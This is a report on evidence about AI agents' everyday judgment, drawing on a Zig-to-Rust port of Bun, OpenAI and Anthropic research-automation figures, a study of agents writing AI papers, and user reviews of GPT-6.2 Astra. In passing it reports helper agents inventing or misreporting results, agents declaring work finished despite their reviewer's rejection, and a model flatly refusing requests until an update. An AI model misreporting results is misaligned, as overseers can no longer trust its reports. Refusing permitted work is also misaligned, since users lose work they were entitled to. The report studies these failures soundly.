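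Sumner lists 19 known regressions that got through, meaning things that had worked and then broke, all since fixed. Most were a different kind of error, caused by code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust drops it from the finished product, and one such check contained a step that Bun needed. Spotting this takes expert knowledge of both languages. Another regression was more like an ordinary oversight. Claude had left in a value labeled as a temporary stand-in, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

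The new version passed the whole test suite on six platforms before Sumner adopted it, and he says it fixes 128 bugs. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The rest of the account comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The task also suited a model unusually well. The old program showed what every part of the new one had to do, and the tests checked most of it, so few constraints stayed hidden for long.

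### OpenAI's "research intern"

AI research rarely comes with such a complete specification. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

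More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A researcher might step in to correct a misunderstanding, supply a missing fact or ask for something different, so an intervention doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error. An AI classifier decided which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

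By October, agents were finishing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March, according to OpenAI's November update. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same update, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, in Russian, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

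| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These results fit poorly with Karpathy's idea that models do best where a computer can check the answer. Code is easier to check than a status report, yet the agents succeeded more often at communication. The coding tasks may have been longer, or the classifier may have applied a looser standard to writing. In any case, code for serving models is specialist work, and failing at it is weak evidence about a model's common sense.

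According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff also said that agents still struggled with research judgment and with planning experiments, and that work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) adds that some researchers complained of "AI slop" and a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth testing. Lacking research taste isn't a commonsense failure, since most adults lack it too. Missing the purpose of an assignment might be one, but the reports don't say how often that happened.

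The staff still valued the agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The pre-training researchers said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They developed some ideas in conversation with Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 18. One researcher said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

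An unreliable agent can save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes one. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a success rate of p, the expected time in hours is

T = 1 + 6(1 − p)

At March's success rate of 13%, T is 6.2 hours, so the researcher would do better without the agent. At October's 35%, T is 4.9 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. But if errors are so hard to spot that checking takes two hours, T rises to 5.9 hours and the gain almost disappears. Only the success rates in this example are real, but it shows how even rare commonsense errors could slow research, because a researcher who can't rule them out has to check everything.

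OpenAI also warns that the success rate may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they give the agents. If they learned to keep the ambiguous ones for themselves, the rate would go up even if the agents' judgment hadn't improved.

### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic reports a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's graph shows models collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the tasks but completing none autonomously.

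Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the 26% figure doesn't show how often a supervisor had to correct Claude or why. The figure is therefore better evidence of increased delegation than of improvement in how well Claude understands its assignments.

Claude can speed up research a great deal without finishing any of it alone. METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration refers to people and models working together. According to the METR report, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause but was much less sure about AI's share. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

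### Why researchers rejected two papers by AI agents

The most detailed evidence about research judgment comes from outside the AI companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't have memorized them or looked them up. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

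The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on how to answer the questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of hours of computation on GPUs. Nearly all of the 11 people who had made predictions about this part expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

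The reviewers, who had written the original papers, gave the agents' persona paper 2 out of 6 and their alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, an author of the original persona paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked the main personality traits by hand and trained on a small dataset without justifying either choice. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected most to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Both reviewers also found the writing dense and unclear, but they praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

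Neither agent tested those ideas adequately. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that the goal was impossible.

Some of these faults are failures of expert judgment, such as not knowing how much data a convincing experiment needs. Others are closer to failures of common sense. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Most people with time and money left would keep working after being told their work wasn't good enough. The agents also broke a plain instruction about the paper's length.

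In about 15 rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its comments covered many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't change the plan, much like the models in SaliTrap that pointed out an impossible premise and then did the calculation anyway.

Kirgis and colleagues relate this to language models' known failure to question the premise of a request, and cite SimpleBench as an illustration. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has shown that models with higher SimpleBench scores do better research. The best models have since roughly matched the human baseline on SimpleBench, so if the link is strong, they should do noticeably better on questions like these two. The coauthors disagree about the cause, and some blame poor reasoning or a tendency to commit too early.

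A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, suggests that the problems aren't specific to one model or its software. This agent worked on the alarm question and made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, but it improved on the earlier agent by finding and using real data instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes to its datasets.

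Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. These biases might explain a borderline rejection, but they can't easily explain scores this low together with the AI reviewers' verdicts.

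The result is stronger evidence against an early superhuman AI researcher than against an early automated coder, because these agents handled the coding well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might speed up its own development without mastering open-ended research, if enough progress comes from improving scores that a program can measure.

### How long agents can work without help

Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in practice. From January to July, OpenAI's agents completed, without intervention, 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. His extrapolation from benchmark scores gave a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours for July.

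Naam uses the November data to estimate a horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The benchmark estimates are now 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled people, and someone who knows the particular project may be up to ten times faster. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. If unfamiliarity accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, or about seven months. Both estimates in months hold only if the two horizons grow at the same rate, which Naam disputes.

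The failures on the shortest tasks are the most relevant to common sense, because long chains of steps can't explain them. Agents failed or needed help on about one in seven tasks that a person could do in under 15 minutes. But a task that is quick for an OpenAI researcher may still require knowledge that most adults lack, and it isn't clear from the success rates how many of these failures came from missing something obvious.

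OpenAI's measures of activity look better than its success rates. Its researchers contributed code faster, and in August the number of experiments per person was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew and that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly slow down the rest. More code and experiments therefore don't guarantee equally fast progress.

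80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes attempts to measure the gap using simulated vending machines and a real cafe and shop run by AI managers. The managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, so everyday judgment probably matters more in their work than in coding.

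### GPT-6.2 Astra and what users want

Many early users of GPT-6.2 Astra described a model that could solve very hard problems but often misread what they wanted. In a review posted on November 27, Zvi Mowshowitz rated its intelligence very high and its wisdom very low. He wrote that working out what the user wanted was "extremely hard" for it, and that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that the user had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence for coding but worse in judgment.

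At the company Every, whose 30-person team tests models on its own work, nobody who tried the model switched back to it. The team found that the model stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

These impressions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often the model misreads a request. Several complaints were about its writing or manner, which have little to do with common sense. Some may also reflect early problems with the product. One user said the model flatly refused his requests until an update fixed the problem.

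Mowshowitz quotes measurements that suggest the opposite. On an alignment test reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. An experienced employee would do both without being told, so the test covers a kind of hidden constraint. But general caution could also raise the score, as with the car wash questions, and 37.6% is still low.

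Astra also set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark that is supposed to measure taste in designing experiments. Mowshowitz warns that leaked material may have raised the score, and Gwern has pointed out serious problems with the test. Neither benchmark tests whether the model did what users meant, so the results don't refute the users' complaints.

### Measuring errors in everyday use

OpenAI's success rates are the closest thing in these reports to an error rate for ordinary work, but they don't separate commonsense errors from other failures. They also come from a company that sells the agents. Sumner's case also has a selection problem, because an engineer whose port failed would have had less reason to write about it.

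Good tools also hide errors from anyone who looks only at the finished product. Bun's 19 known regressions remained after compilers, reviewers and tests had caught other errors. At one stage the compiler alone had reported about 16,000. In the research runs, the lead agents caught five cases of helper agents inventing or misreporting results, and none of these reached the final papers. A forecaster can reasonably ignore an error that takes a few seconds of computing to fix, but anyone assessing whether the model has common sense has to count it.

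A useful study would take a random sample of ordinary requests and have people sort the failures by cause, such as an unclear request, a broken tool, missing specialist knowledge or an overlooked everyday condition. If models overlooked an everyday condition in 1% of requests, estimating that rate to within 0.3 percentage points would take about 4,200 requests. The researchers would also need to ask what each user had meant, since a fluent answer to the wrong question can look like a success. To inform the forecasts, they should record how long it took someone to notice and repair each error, because that time determines how much the errors slow the work.
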